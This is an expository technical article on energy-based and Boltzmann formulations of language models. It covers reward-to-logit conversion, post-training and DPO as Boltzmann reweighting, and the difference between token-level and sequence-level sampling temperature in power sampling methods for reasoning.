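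P(s) = P₀(s) · exp(Σ λ_i f_i(s)) / Z.

Here P₀ is a simpler language model, such as a trigram model, and a feature can be anything a program can compute from the sentence. This is the Boltzmann reweighting with P₀ as the reference distribution. Z is now a single constant, so a speech recogniser can compare two transcriptions of a recording without computing it.

To find useful features, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, ran a simple parser over real text and text generated by a trigram model, and compared how often each grammatical pattern occurred. A pattern that is equally common in both gets a weight of zero. If 95% of real sentences contain a verb but only 80% of the trigram model's sentences do, the fitted weight is log 4.75 and Z is 4, so sentences with a verb become 19% more likely and the others become four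 times rarer. This lowers the log-loss by 0.094 per sentence. For a 20-word sentence, that is about 0.005 per word, which lowers perplexity by about half a percent. A whole-sentence model therefore needs many good features to improve much on its reference model.

### Residual energy-based models

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, replaced the hand-written features with a neural network that reads a whole text and returns one energy. The formula is otherwise the one that Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu (2001) had used in *Whole-sentence exponential language models*:

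P(x) = P_LM(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where P_LM is a trained language model that stays fixed. They called E the residual energy, since it only has to correct what the language model gets wrong. Dai and Du point out that the residual form adds no flexibility, because adding log P_LM(x) to an ordinary energy turns it into a residual one. It does make training much easier.

Deng and colleagues trained the energy network by noise-contrastive estimation, with the language model as the noise source. P_LM then cancels from the log-odds that a text is real, so the energy network itself is the classifier.

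Deng and colleagues tested how well models continued passages of 120 tokens by another 40. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On news articles, a language model with 203 million parameters had a perplexity of 14.9. Doubling its size lowered this to 13.9, while using the same number of extra parameters for an energy network lowered it to 12.4. Most of the gain seems to have come from attending to tokens in both directions. In an earlier comparison, an energy network that could attend only to earlier tokens did about as well as the larger language model.

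To generate text, the program drew 10,000 continuations from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E). People preferred the results to an ordinary language model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons, though they still tended to prefer human text. The method can only choose among texts that the language model generates, so it fails if that model is poor.

Deng and colleagues also worked out the next-token probabilities of their model. Each token's probability is its probability under the language model multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the average of exp(−E) over all the ways the language model might continue after that token, and the denominator is the same average taken before the token is chosen. Both averages are partition functions over possible continuations. At the last of the 40 positions, only 50,096 continuations are possible, so a program can check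 them all. Earlier positions require an estimate from samples.

### From rewards to logits

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, turned this relationship into an exact two-way conversion. They use rewards, which are energies with the sign reversed, and set T = 1. The reward for adding token y to the text so far, s, is r(s, y). The total reward R of a text is the sum of its token rewards, and its probability is exp(R)/Z. Any reward for whole texts can be written as such a sum by giving the full reward to the last token and zero to the others.

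The goal is to find next-token logits q(s, y) that produce the same distribution. Write V(s) for the log-sum-exp of the logits after s:

V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, y)), summed over the possible next tokens y.

The conversion starts at the end of the text and works backwards. If y is the marker that ends the text, its logit is just its reward. Otherwise

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y).

The logit q(s, y) is the token's own reward r(s, y) plus V(next s), the log-partition function of everything that could come after it. Each next-token probability is exp(q(s, y) − V(s)), which equals exp(r(s, y) + V(next s) − V(s)). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text adds their exponents, and every V cancels except the first. The text's probability is therefore the exponential of its total reward minus V at the start, so V at the start is log Z.

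Take texts of exactly two tokens, each a or b, with the whole reward on the second token.

| Text | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | 0.058 |
| ab | 2 | 7.389 | 0.426 |
| ba | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.258 |
| bb | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.258 |

Here Z is 17.35. After a, the sum over continuations is 8.389, so the first-token logit of a is log 8.389 = 2.127. After b, the sum is 8.963 and the logit is 2.193. Softmax then gives a probability of 0.483 to a and 0.517 to b. The most probable text starts with a, but b is the more likely first token because both of its continuations have high weight.

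V is minus the free energy of the futures, so it equals their mean reward plus their entropy. After a, the mean reward is 1.76 and the entropy is 0.37. After b, they are 1.50 and 0.69. The difference in entropy is slightly larger than the difference in reward, so V is higher after b. The same trade-off determines whether a physical system is more likely to be in a few low-energy states or in many states of higher energy.

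A program that always picks the most likely next token can miss the most probable complete text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the point that finding that text can be hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute.

The reverse conversion subtracts the same quantity: r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s followed by y). So every autoregressive model has a reward for each whole text, but that reward is not the sum of the text's raw logits. In the example, the logits of ab add up to 2.127 + 2 = 4.127 and those of ba to 2.193 + 1.5 = 3.693. These sums differ by 0.434, while the rewards differ by 0.5. The sum of logits differs from the reward by only a constant if V is the same after every unfinished text.

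Computing rewards from logits takes one short sum per token, whereas computing logits from rewards takes a sum over every possible continuation. The similar recursion for a linear-chain model is fast because different prefixes lead to the same few states. In a language model each prefix is a separate state, so the recursion can't combine them.

In reinforcement learning, this recursion is the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. The soft version replaces the maximum over next actions with a log-sum-exp. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes the correspondence between the fields, in which a language model is a policy, the texts so far are its states and the tokens are its actions. Blondel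 and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule of probability alone. Any distribution over texts factorises into next-token probabilities in exactly one way, and writing the distribution in Boltzmann form turns this factorisation into the recursion.

The conversion works for any distribution a language model has learned, so it doesn't by itself make the model thermal. A language model also generates text from left to right in a single pass, without the repeated random moves that bring a magnet or a Boltzmann machine to equilibrium.

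### How next-token training includes the future

A model trained only to predict the next token can end up with the free energy of all possible futures in its logits without ever adding up those futures, because the proportions in the training data already reflect the sum. Suppose we draw 1,000 texts from the two-token distribution above and train a model on them. About 483 of the texts start with the token a, so the model learns to predict it with probability 0.483.

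Blondel and colleagues prove that a next-token model and an energy-based model of whole texts have the same lowest possible loss on any data, and that they give the same distribution at that loss. This is because the log-losses for a text's tokens add up to the log-loss for the whole text.

This bears on a dispute about next-token prediction. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued that training a model on correct text, one token at a time, can keep it from learning to plan. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective isn't the cause, since its minimum includes the value of every possible continuation, and that the failures come from not reaching that minimum. This seems right, but it leaves open how close training gets in practice. The lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for the ICML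 2026 conference describes a model that predicts the next word perfectly as "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance", but no actual model predicts perfectly.

### Post-training as Boltzmann reweighting

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to give better answers. This is post-training. In the common version, a second network, the reward model, scores each answer, and training maximises

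mean reward − β · D(Q‖R),

where Q is the model being trained, R is the model it started from, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. With energy equal to minus reward and T equal to β, this is the free energy with a reference distribution, upside down. The variational principle gives the best possible Q straight away:

Q*(y) = R(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z depends on the prompt. The Boltzmann form is not just notation here. The reward comes from outside the model, so it fixes the energies independently of the probabilities.

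The reference model R corresponds to the density of states in physics. In a gas, the probability of a given energy is exp(−E/T)/Z times the number of states with that energy. In post-training, the probability of a given reward is exp(reward/β)/Z times the probability that the reference model earns it. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are good, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 1, the optimal model gives 23% good answers. At β = 0.25 it gives 86%, and at β = 0.1 it gives 99.96%. An answer that the reference model never produces has probability zero at any β.

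Post-training and physics share a derivation, but the reason for the entropy term differs. The heat-bath argument gets the exponential by counting the states of the bath, whereas in post-training developers choose to add the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied. Some researchers have tried other divergences, which can lead to power laws, as they do in classifiers. Dai and Du's general formula implies that some of these power laws assign zero probability to every text whose reward is too low.

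The recursion also shows which logits post-training should change. Each of the reference model's logits changes by the token's reward plus the log of an average over the reference model's possible continuations. In the two-token example with β = 1, suppose the reference model starts with *a* 80% of the time and picks the second token at random. The optimal model starts with *a* 79% of the time, but after *a* it picks *b* 88% of the time instead of 50%, and the probability of the best text rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

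The optimum Q* is hard to sample from even though its formula is known. One can draw many answers from the reference model and pick one in proportion to exp(reward/β), as Deng and colleagues did with their energies. This needs roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the divergence of the optimum from the reference, so 10,000 draws are enough for a D of about 9. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead. The gap between the objective and its maximum is β·D(Q‖Q*), so raising the objective always brings the model Q closer to the Boltzmann distribution. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe post-training as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. Next-token training on a corpus was easier because the next-token frequencies in the corpus already included the sum over futures. No corpus drawn from Q* exists, so post-training has to sample futures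 from the model and score them to find the good ones.

### How direct preference optimisation cancels Z

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

which is Luce's choice rule with two options. The usual procedure fits a reward model to these choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps. They solve the formula for the optimum for the reward:

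reward(y) = β · log(Q*(y)/R(y)) + β · log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so log Z cancels. The resulting formula for people's choices contains only Q* and R, and a program can compute both by multiplying next-token probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces Q* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to predict the recorded choices.

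The same cancellation lets the Metropolis algorithm run without Z. It also removes a free constant for each prompt, like the one in a classifier's logits, which the data could never determine. In effect, DPO sets this constant so that Z equals 1.

The optimal model depends strongly on β. Suppose people prefer one answer to another three times out of four, so that the rewards differ by log 3, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. At β = 1, the optimal model gives the preferred answer three times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 3^10, or about 59,000.

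Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one task the models wrote film reviews, and a known classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference, even when PPO could use the true reward. Since the two methods have the same objective, the difference must come from how well each optimises it. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

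Because of this cancellation, the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two compared answers, each relative to the reference. If both fall by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to answers that nobody compared. The exact result therefore requires enough comparisons to cover the answers that matter. It also requires people to choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, an empirical assumption that could be wrong.

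### Limits of a fixed network

The conversion between rewards and logits treats both as unrestricted functions, like tables with a separate entry for every possible text, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and does a fixed amount of computation per token. An energy network can read a finished text in both directions, whereas a next-token network has to estimate the value of all possible continuations from the preceding tokens alone.

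Blondel and colleagues bound how far a model can diverge from its target when its logits are imperfect. If every logit is within ε of its ideal value, then log Z at each step is off by at most ε, so the log-probability of each token is off by at most 2ε. Over a text of at most L tokens, the divergence is therefore at most 2Lε. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, this allows a very large divergence of 20. This bound is very loose, though. Because errors in the logits partly cancel in the average, Hoeffding's lemma gives a bound of Lε²/2, which is 0.05 in this case. Both bounds use the largest error in any context, including contexts that almost never occur and on which a model gets hardly any training.

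The same group tested the theory on models small enough to compute Z exactly. A vocabulary of eight tokens and a length of four give 4,096 possible texts, and four tokens and a length of eight give 65,536. They trained an energy network that took the whole text as input and a next-token network of the same design, with about 3,600 or 77,000 parameters. The two reached the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. After conversion by the recursion, the energy network's scores closely matched the next-token network's logits. In one set of runs, the target distribution put almost all its probability on a single text. The divergence went to zero while the logits stayed far apart, because very different logits can give nearly the same probabilities when one option is far more likely than the rest. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they used random distributions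 over small sets of texts, so they don't show how well a large model approximates the value of the future in real language.

In 2021, Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues showed that some distributions have a score that is quick to compute for any complete text, but next-token probabilities that are NP-hard even to approximate. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) both cite this result.

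A simple construction shows why. Suppose each text is a logical formula followed by either the word "none" or a list of true and false values that satisfies the formula. All such texts get the same weight, and all others get zero. A complete text is easy to check by plugging in the values. But if N lists of values satisfy the formula, the probability that "none" follows it is 1/(1 + N). For the formula "x or y, and not z", N is 3 and the probability is 1/4. If no values satisfy the formula, the probability is 1, and otherwise it is at most 1/2, so even a rough estimate of this probability would reveal whether the formula has a solution, which is the original NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time next-token model can give that estimate for every formula.

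The difficulty also affects post-training with automatic checks. Suppose a language model writes answers and a quick test rejects some of them. The answers that pass follow a Boltzmann distribution in which passing texts have zero energy and failing texts have infinite energy. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, then for some language model and quick test, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the texts that pass. A program can still sample the distribution by generating answers and discarding the failures, but this is slow if few pass.

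*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* compares the choice between the two kinds of model to a change in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for producing a linguistic form with direct statements of what a good form looks like. The statements were simpler, but they did not specify how to find the form that best satisfies them.

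These hardness results concern the worst case, and we can conclude little from them about ordinary text. They do suggest why a model can benefit from writing out its reasoning before it answers. A fixed network can do only a limited amount of computation for the first token of an answer, and each intermediate step adds more. *Beyond Autoregression* notes that enough such steps extend what next-token transformers can express. Blondel and colleagues list the effect of reasoning steps on their equivalence as an open problem.

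## Sampling temperature for one token and for a whole text

Most programs that run a language model have a temperature setting, T, and divide the logits by T before each softmax. This is the same as raising every next-token probability to the power 1/T and normalising again. For one token, the result is exactly a Boltzmann distribution at temperature T, with minus the log-probability as the energy. This doesn't hold for a whole text, because the program normalises at every step and the normalising sum depends on the preceding tokens.

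Let N_t be the sum of p(token | text so far)^(1/T) over the vocabulary at step t. Multiplying the rescaled next-token probabilities along a text of n tokens gives

p(text)^(1/T) / (N₁ · N₂ · … · N_n).

Sampling one token at a time at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and divides by a sum that depends on the preceding tokens. A Boltzmann distribution over whole texts is p(text)^(1/T)/Z, where Z is the sum of p(text)^(1/T) over all texts and is therefore the same for every text. At T = 1 all these sums equal 1, and both methods give the model's own distribution. At other temperatures they generally differ, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that they agree "a common misconception".

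### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, with p(ab) = 0.44 and p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.28, and never writes aa. The first token is therefore a with probability 0.44. After a, the next token is always b, and after b the two tokens are equally likely. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares every probability and then normalises.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token-level | T = 0.5, sequence-level |
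|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ab | 0.440 | 0.382 | 0.553 |
| Probability of ba | 0.280 | 0.309 | 0.224 |
| Probability of bb | 0.280 | 0.309 | 0.224 |
| Mean energy | 1.074 | 1.100 | 1.023 |
| Entropy | 1.074 | 1.093 | 0.998 |

Token-level sampling weights the first tokens a and b by 0.44² and (0.28 + 0.28)², so b is more likely. Sequence-level sampling weights them by 0.44² and 0.28² + 0.28², so a is more likely. The normaliser N₁ is 0.507 for every text, but N₂ is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, and dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of the texts that start with b.

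The energy of a text here is −log p(text), which is 0.821 for ab and 1.273 for the other two. Cooling a canonical ensemble, such as the sequence-level distribution, can never raise its mean energy. With token-level sampling, however, cooling raises the mean energy from 1.074 to 1.100, and the mean approaches 1.273 as T goes to zero, because the program then always starts with b. The heat capacity is therefore negative, and researchers have also measured negative heat capacities in real language models. The entropy rises as well, so the colder setting gives slightly more varied texts.

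One can still write the token-level distribution in Boltzmann form, with −log p(text) + T·(log N₁ + … + log N_n) as the energy and Z = 1. But this energy changes with T, so the proof that heat capacity is never negative, which assumes a fixed energy, does not apply.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.9. The next token is certain after *a*, but after *b* 50,000 tokens are equally likely. At T = 0.5, token-level sampling chooses *a* first 1.2% of the time, while sequence-level sampling does so 99.8% of the time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

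### What token-level sampling leaves out

The difference comes entirely from the continuations. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that sequence-level sampling gives each candidate token the weight

p(token | text so far)^(1/T) · ζ(token),

where ζ is the sum of p(continuation)^(1/T) over everything that could follow the token. Token-level sampling uses the same weight without ζ. This ζ is a partition function over possible futures, the same kind of quantity that the recursion from rewards to logits adds to each token. In the example ζ is 1 for a and 0.5 for b, so the weights are 0.194 and 0.157, and a comes first 55% of the time. For the last token of a text of fixed length nothing follows, so ζ is 1 and the two methods agree.

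Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the correction as an entropy. With α = 1/T, the Rényi entropy of a distribution Q is

H_α(Q) = log(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α),

which tends to Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1 and gives likely outcomes more influence when α is above 1. Going from token-level to sequence-level sampling multiplies the odds of token a against token b by

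exp((α − 1)·(H_α(futures after b) − H_α(futures after a))).

In the example the two entropies are log 2 and 0, so the odds of token *a* double, from 0.62 to 1.23. At low temperatures, sequence-level sampling therefore favours tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where an early token can look good on average and still commit the model to a line of argument with no likely ending.

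Summing over all continuations is as impractical here as in the recursion from rewards to logits. The Metropolis algorithm avoids this sum because it needs only the unnormalised weight p(text)^(1/T) of each finished text, which is easy to compute.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du call p(text)^α/Z the power distribution. To sample from it, their program starts with an ordinary sample from the model and then repeatedly revises it. Each revision picks a position at random, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest at a low token-level temperature. The program accepts the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

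min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]),

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. This is the Metropolis rule with a correction, due to W. K. Hastings, for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. Z cancels.

The rule simplifies if the rewriting uses the token-level temperature 1/α, as it did in their reasoning experiments. The factors of p^α then cancel too, leaving the product of the normalisers N_t along the new text divided by the product along the old one. In the two-token example with α = 2, a move from ab to ba is accepted half the time, and a move from ba to ab is always accepted. These acceptance rates turn the token-level probabilities, 0.38 for ab and 0.31 for ba, into the sequence-level ones, 0.55 and 0.22.

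Temperature is closer to its physical meaning here than in ordinary text generation. The revisions satisfy detailed balance, so the sampler has an equilibrium, but it can get stuck before reaching it. To reduce this problem, the program builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten revisions after adding each block. Each revision can go back to any earlier position.

Several groups had suggested that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers mostly sharpens the distribution a model already has, so that likely solutions become likelier. If so, sampling from a sharpened distribution should give similar gains without training. Karan and Du tested this by comparing power sampling at α = 4 with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, which they ran on the training questions of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The table gives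 the percentage of correct answers on 500 held-out MATH problems, the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | T = 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Token-level, T = 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
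| Qwen2.5-7B | T = 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Token-level, T = 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | T = 1 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Token-level, T = 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Token-level cooling accounts for most of the improvement over T = 1 in most of these comparisons, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Power sampling scored above the cooled model in every case in the table, by 3 to 8 points on MATH500. Some of the gaps are small for tests of this size. For example, power sampling's lead over GRPO with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval is about six problems. Its largest lead over GRPO is 60 points, with Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. About 52 of these points are its gain over the original model, and the other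 8 arise because GRPO made the model worse at programming.

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Karan and Du allowed several attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The GRPO model gained less and less from extra attempts, while power sampling kept improving and ended level with the original model. They take this as a sign that power sampling keeps answers varied.

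### Faster samplers and a hidden bias

With ten revisions per block, the sampler generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as a single answer needs. The revisions also have to run one after another, so the delay grows by more than that factor. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) timed the sampler on Qwen2.5-7B in *Power-SMC* and found that it took 28 times as long as ordinary generation.

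Their alternative generates many texts in parallel at token-level temperature 1/α and weights each one. They prove that, of all rules that use only the text so far, only this temperature makes the weight at each step independent of the token drawn. Each text's weight is then the product of the normalisers N_t. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the program copies them and drops the others. In the two-token example, texts starting with a keep twice the weight of those starting with b, which corrects 38% to 55%. The exponent can also rise gradually from 1 to α, as annealed importance sampling moves through intermediate energies. The method scored 71.5% on MATH500, against 70.6% for the original sampler, and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation. A graphics processor handles the parallel texts together, so the method saves waiting time more than computation.

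Ji and colleagues instead estimate ζ directly. For each of the most likely next tokens, they sample several continuations from the model and average p(continuation)^(α−1) over them. This is more than ten times faster than the original sampler, with similar accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues kept the Metropolis approach but changed where the revisions start. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may both be likely texts, but switching between them means returning to the early token that set the method. A position picked at random usually falls later, while the proof is being worked out. Their program more often starts from positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped. In a test on MATH500, rewriting from such positions gave distinct final answers in 63% of attempts, against 47% from positions without a jump. For an idealised tree of possible arguments, they prove that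 the number of revisions needed with this method grows with the number of decisions in a text. Under the same assumptions, the number needed with random positions can grow with the text's length.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the rival samplers themselves, which gives the fairest comparison so far. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, ordinary sampling scored 35.9%, token-level cooling 62.3%, and the sequence-level methods between 67.4% and 71.9%, with their own scoring highest. On the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the same model scored 2.0% with ordinary sampling, 5.7% with cooling and 9.4% with the best sequence-level methods. Ordinary sampling with this model scored 49.8% on MATH500 in Karan and Du's experiments, so differences in set-up can matter more than differences between samplers. Power sampling uses more computation than generating a single answer, so Zhou and colleagues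 also compared their sampler with a method that generates many answers within the same token budget and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability. Their sampler beat this method in all six comparisons when the answers came from ordinary sampling, and in five of six when they came from cooled sampling.

The original program has a flaw that breaks detailed balance. When it rewrites the end of a text, it generates only up to the text's current length, so a revision can shorten a text but never lengthen it. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, show the effect with a model that at each step writes the letter *a* or an end marker with equal probability, for at most two steps. At α = 2 the sampler should stop immediately two-thirds of the time. Instead it does so half the time, and otherwise returns a single *a* with no end marker, which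 should have probability zero. Extra revisions cannot fix this. The published scores of power sampling therefore do not come from the exact power distribution, both because of this flaw and because the program makes only a small number of revisions.

Their corrected sampler also borrows parallel tempering from the simulation of magnets. Several copies of a system run at different temperatures and sometimes swap states. Copies with a low α explore, and those with a high α refine what the others find. A swap always succeeds if the low-α copy holds the more probable text. Otherwise it succeeds with probability exp(−Δα·Δlog p), where Δα and Δlog p are the absolute differences between the two copies' exponents and between their texts' log-probabilities.

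One can also change the energy itself. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, add a term that favours texts for which the inner layers' predictions of the next token stay uncertain through more of the network. The term alone is a weak sign of correctness, but adding it raised accuracy by a median of about 4 points across twelve combinations of model and test.

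### When colder sampling gives better answers

None of these samplers checks whether an answer is right. They work only if probable texts tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato give the exact condition: under the power distribution, the rate at which accuracy changes with α is

d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, log p(text)),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the calculation that gives the heat capacity, with correctness in place of energy. In the two-token example, if ab is the right answer, going from α = 1 to α = 2 raises accuracy from 44% to 55%. If ba is right, accuracy falls from 28% to 22%.

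A control experiment used a network with random weights. Power sampling raised the average log-probability per token of the network's texts from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at zero. The method can only exploit a link between probability and correctness that a model has already learned from its training data.

The power distribution is also the exact optimum of a form of post-training. If the reward for a text is its log-probability under the reference model R, the optimum R(y)·exp(reward(y)/β)/Z becomes R(y)^(1 + 1/β)/Z, where β is the penalty strength, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. This suggests moving the extra computation from sampling into training. Tomihari and Sato drew solutions to 500 mathematics problems by power sampling and fine-tuned the same model on them. At token-level temperature 0.25, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH500, while the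 original model scored 68.3% at that temperature and 71.4% with power sampling. The fine-tuned model learned to imitate a distribution over whole texts while generating one token at a time. This is possible for the same reason that ordinary next-token training takes later tokens into account.

Higher accuracy per text can still lead to worse final answers. People often generate several solutions with a model and take the most frequent answer. In the two-token example, if ba and bb are two ways of writing the correct answer and ab is a wrong one, the correct answer has 56% of the probability at T = 1 and wins the vote if enough texts are sampled. Under the power distribution at T = 0.5, the wrong answer has 55% and wins instead.

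The vote can fail even when the correct texts gain probability. Suppose three texts with probability 0.13 each give the correct answer, one text with probability 0.26 gives a wrong answer, and 35 texts with probability 0.01 each give a different wrong answer. Squaring the probabilities and normalising them raises the correct answer's share from 39% to 42%. But the main wrong answer's share rises from 26% to 56%, because its single text was the most probable.

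Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this pattern in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They had three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters generate eight solutions per problem in programming, olympiad-style mathematics and physics, then weighted the votes as the power distribution with α = 4 would. Weighted voting did worse than equal voting in seven of nine cases. In one representative case, the average probability of correct solutions rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

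The largest drop was Nemotron's on the olympiad problems, from 34.1% to 15.7%. A single unweighted solution scored 21.5%, so the most probable of the eight solutions must have been right less often than a random one. Tomihari and Sato's covariance would be negative in this case. One possible reason is length, since a long, careful solution has a lower total probability than a short, hasty one.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the same α has very different effects on different problems. For α close to 1, the KL divergence of the power distribution from the model's own is about

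½(α − 1)² · Var(log p(text)).

The variance is the heat capacity at T = 1. In the two-token example it is 0.050, so the formula gives 0.0252 for α = 2, close to the exact divergence of 0.0254. For long solutions, the variance can be large for some problems and small for others, so one temperature leaves some distributions almost unchanged and collapses others onto a single text. Their remedy replaces each solution's log-probability with its rank among solutions to the same problem, and stops increasing the weight near the top of the ranking. This removed the large losses. Five of the nine cases showed gains, and the worst loss was 1.0 point. However, weights that depend on rank no longer correspond to a temperature.

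### What the setting has to do with heat and truth

Another objection to the thermal language concerns the hardware. In a gas, temperature determines how the system exchanges energy with its surroundings. In a language model, T is a number in a program. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, calls it a "decoupled hyperparameter" because it is independent of the chip's temperature, and neither temperature depends on whether the output is right. A graphics processor draws about 400 watts while generating text, and the energy it uses per token depends on the network's design and the length of the text so far, not on whether the token is correct. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT·log 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the physical temperature. This minimum does not depend on whether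 the bit was right either.

This part of the argument is correct for digital hardware. Running a chip hotter does not change the model's probabilities, and doubling the temperature setting does not heat anything. The energies in a softmax are not in joules. But this separation comes from the digital hardware, not from the Boltzmann formula. In circuits that sample with electrical noise, the strength of the noise sets the temperature of the distribution.

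The weights, the temperature T and the text so far determine the entropy of the next-token distribution. From this, Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, draw the stronger conclusion that the entropy is "therefore independent" of whether the text resembles the training data or requires the model to go beyond it. This does not follow, because a function of the text can depend on any property of the text, including how closely it resembles the training data.

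Gamal Eldin made a similar claim in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it in the November 2026 version, which gives a counterexample. One text may lead to the logits (0, 0), with an entropy of 0.693, and another to (log 99, 0), with an entropy of 0.056. Both take the same computation, but if the first text is a hard question and the second an easy one, entropy distinguishes them.

Both papers rely on the same experiments. Gamal Eldin gave three Llama models 18 physics questions: six from textbooks, six with altered laws of nature, and six in very exotic settings. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, got 100%, 67% and 17% (one question) right, while its average entropy per token stayed between 0.091 and 0.103. In a larger test, GPT-4o-mini answered 1,000 problems at each of three levels of difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 81.9% and then 61.8%, while the average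 entropies were 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186.

Average entropy can be nearly the same on easy and hard problems even if entropy identifies every wrong answer. Suppose that on easy problems 95% of answers are right, with an entropy of 0.15, and the wrong ones have an entropy of 0.60. On hard problems, 62% are right, with an entropy of 0.10, and the wrong ones have an entropy of 0.326. The averages are then 0.173 and 0.186, close to the measured values, yet a threshold of 0.2 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Gamal Eldin now accepts this, cites earlier work in which entropy predicts correctness better than chance, and says that an analysis of individual answers is under way. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer also hides any signal in the few that matter.

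T can still affect correctness. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 50% to 69%. The softmax formula doesn't refer to truth, but training has made true statements more probable in many contexts, and T determines how strongly the sampler favours probable statements. Tomihari and Sato's covariance measures this connection for whole texts, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

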